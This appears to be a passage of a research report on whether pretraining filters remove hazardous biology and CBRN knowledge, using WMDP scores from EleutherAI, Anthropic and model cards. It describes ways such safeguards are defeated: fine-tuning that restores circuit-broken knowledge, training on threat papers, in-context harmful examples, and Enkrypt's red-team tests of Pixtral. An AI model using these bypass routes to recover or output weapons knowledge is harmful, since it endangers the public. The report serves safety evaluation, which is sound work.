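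The strong filter used a list of 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. It deleted every document containing at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weak filter was the same in the main part, but in the final phase it used a classifier to check the documents that the word list had flagged, and it deleted about half as many as the strong filter.

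| EleutherAI model | WMDP biology | Above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 37% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 22% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 20% |

Comparing Muse Glimmer's 86.5% directly with the strong filter's 39.91% would be misleading, because EleutherAI's models are much smaller and trained on far less text. Even the unfiltered one scored only 52.79%. The more useful figure is the proportion of the above-chance score that the strong filter removed, which was (52.79 − 39.91) / (52.79 − 25), or 46%.

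Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on CBRN weapons in general, reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models on the same number of examples, with and without a filter. The filter they chose reduced the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the filter removed a third of that margin. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

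These proportions give a rough upper limit on the score of a model filtered this effectively. A model that would have answered every WMDP question correctly without a filter would score 75% if the filter removed a third of its above-chance score, and about 65% if it removed 46%. Every model in the earlier table scored at least 84.8% in biology, so any filter used on them must have removed a smaller share of the above-chance score than the filters in the two experiments did.

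The evidence is weaker for chemistry, where Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.6-27B both scored almost exactly 75%. A filter as effective as Anthropic's could have produced that result only if the model would have scored nearly perfectly without it. This is unlikely, because even Muse Spark scored only 85.6%.

This comparison tests how much effect a filter had, not whether one was used. The same filter might have a smaller effect on a larger model. If a filter misses 2% of the relevant documents, a collection thirty times the size of EleutherAI's would still contain many of them after filtering.

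### Other explanations for a high score

A company may have used a weapons filter that did not lower its model's WMDP score, in which case outsiders could not detect the filter from that score. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of recognizing harmful documents and tested most of them on examples written by a language model. The two best classifiers scored 0.96 and 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many harmful documents a classifier catches with how often its flags are correct. But models trained on data filtered with both classifiers did slightly better on WMDP than models trained without a filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial examples.

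Since WMDP covers facts that are not dangerous in themselves, a developer might also choose to keep them and filter out only detailed production methods. Such a filter could work perfectly and leave the WMDP score unchanged. Meta's claim about Muse Spark could be true if Meta used a filter of this kind.

Models can also get answers right without knowing the subject. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, higher than either of its filtered models. It also gave three other models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. The random-guessing baseline of 25% is too low for models that can do this well from the options alone. With a baseline of 50%, Muse Glimmer's above-chance score in biology falls from 82% to 73%.

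But elimination can't explain most of Muse Glimmer's result. All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly without seeing the questions themselves, so EleutherAI set these aside as too easy to guess, leaving 868 harder ones. Muse Glimmer's 86.5% corresponds to about 1,101 correct answers out of 1,273. Even if it got all 405 easy questions right, it must have answered at least about 696 of the harder ones correctly, or 80%. EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored 43.20% on these and the two filtered ones about 34%. This assumes that Meta counted every question, but it normally leaves out any that a model refuses.

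Reasoning is harder to rule out because Muse Glimmer always reasons before it answers, so it may reconstruct a fact that was not in its training data. Meta's results suggest that extra reasoning helps a little: Muse Spark Contemplating, the parallel version of Muse Spark, scored 90.3% in biology, 1.9 points more than Muse Spark. A malicious user can still get a fact that the model works out this way, so the test result matters for safety even when it is weak evidence about the filter.

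Some models may also have been trained on the WMDP answers. WMDP has been public since March 2024, and Muse Glimmer's training data runs to January 2026. If that data included web pages with the questions and answers, the model could have memorized them. Outsiders can look for signs of memorization by giving a model half a question and checking whether it produces the rest word for word.

### When a model scores low

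A low score also has several possible causes. The model may be small, have had little training on multiple-choice tests, or have been trained not to output what it learned. Outsiders with access to the weights can distinguish some of these causes.

EleutherAI tested whether its weakly filtered model scored lower than its unfiltered one because it was less familiar with multiple-choice questions. It trained both models on 98,764 multiple-choice examples, after removing any that might teach hazardous biology. Both improved by about two points on the harder WMDP questions, and the gap between them stayed almost the same. The filtered model's lower score was therefore due to missing knowledge rather than lack of practice with the format.

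EleutherAI also removed the options from the prompt and compared the probability that a model gave to each answer separately, which makes it much harder to answer by elimination. The unfiltered model scored 36.34% on this version, while the strongly filtered one scored 24.44%, no better than guessing. The multiple-choice format had made the filtered model seem more knowledgeable than it was. Meta's card gives only one WMDP biology score for Muse Glimmer, but outsiders could run the version without options on the released weights.

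Further training can show whether a model lacks knowledge or has it but doesn't display it. EleutherAI compared its filtered models with models it had trained on unfiltered data and then altered with "circuit breaking", a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of a chosen subject. Both approaches lowered WMDP scores. EleutherAI then trained all the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. The filtered models did not improve, but the circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights.

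They also trained the models on about 300 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, longer than any of the others. One such attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which many university groups could afford. A low WMDP score that stayed low after training on ordinary text would be good evidence that an open-weight model had never learned the material. The reason could be a filter, a small model or a small training collection.

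Gemma 3 would suit such tests, since Google describes its CBRN knowledge as low but has not published its scores. In EleutherAI's tests, the base model of the 4-billion-parameter version scored 61.04% on WMDP biology, 8 points more than EleutherAI's larger unfiltered model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.43% after post-training. These results don't contradict Google's description, because Google used its own questions and did not define "low". But they make it unlikely that Google removed most of the biology that WMDP covers from Gemma 3's data.

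### Enkrypt's tests of Pixtral

Outside testers more often check whether a model will produce harmful answers than what information its weights contain. Enkrypt AI's May 2025 report also found that Mistral's Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B were about 60 times more likely than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text related to child sexual exploitation.

Enkrypt sells tools for testing and protecting AI systems, so it benefits when companies worry about unsafe models. Its findings therefore need independent confirmation, though this interest is no reason to dismiss them. Mistral has published the weights of both models, so other researchers can run similar tests.

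Like the CBRN figures, this ratio mainly reflects how often each model refuses. If Pixtral answers 60 of 100 dangerous questions and a closed model answers 2, Pixtral is 30 times more likely to give a harmful answer, even if both learned the same facts in pretraining.

The results on child exploitation do not show that Mistral trained on abuse material. A model that can write a persuasive message and knows how children talk can combine the two into a grooming message. The filter Mistral described to Thorn removes images that contain nudity, and it could remove all of them without affecting this ability.

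Filtering can make some harmful outputs easier to obtain. EleutherAI tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, one of which had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. When the prompt included examples of harmful answers, the filtered model was much more likely than the unfiltered one to follow them. It was only slightly better at resisting retraining on harmful examples.

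EleutherAI's explanation is that filtering is effective against precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not against general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance. A model needs few specific facts to write an insult or try to answer a dangerous question. If this is right, a toxic reply from Pixtral would be weak evidence about Mistral's filters, because a carefully filtered model might give the same reply.

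Accurate technical answers are better evidence, but only if experts check them, since a model can describe a chemical process fluently and get it wrong. Testers also have to keep the relevant facts out of the prompt. EleutherAI's filtered models struggled with questions about biological threats, but did well on them when given a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer.
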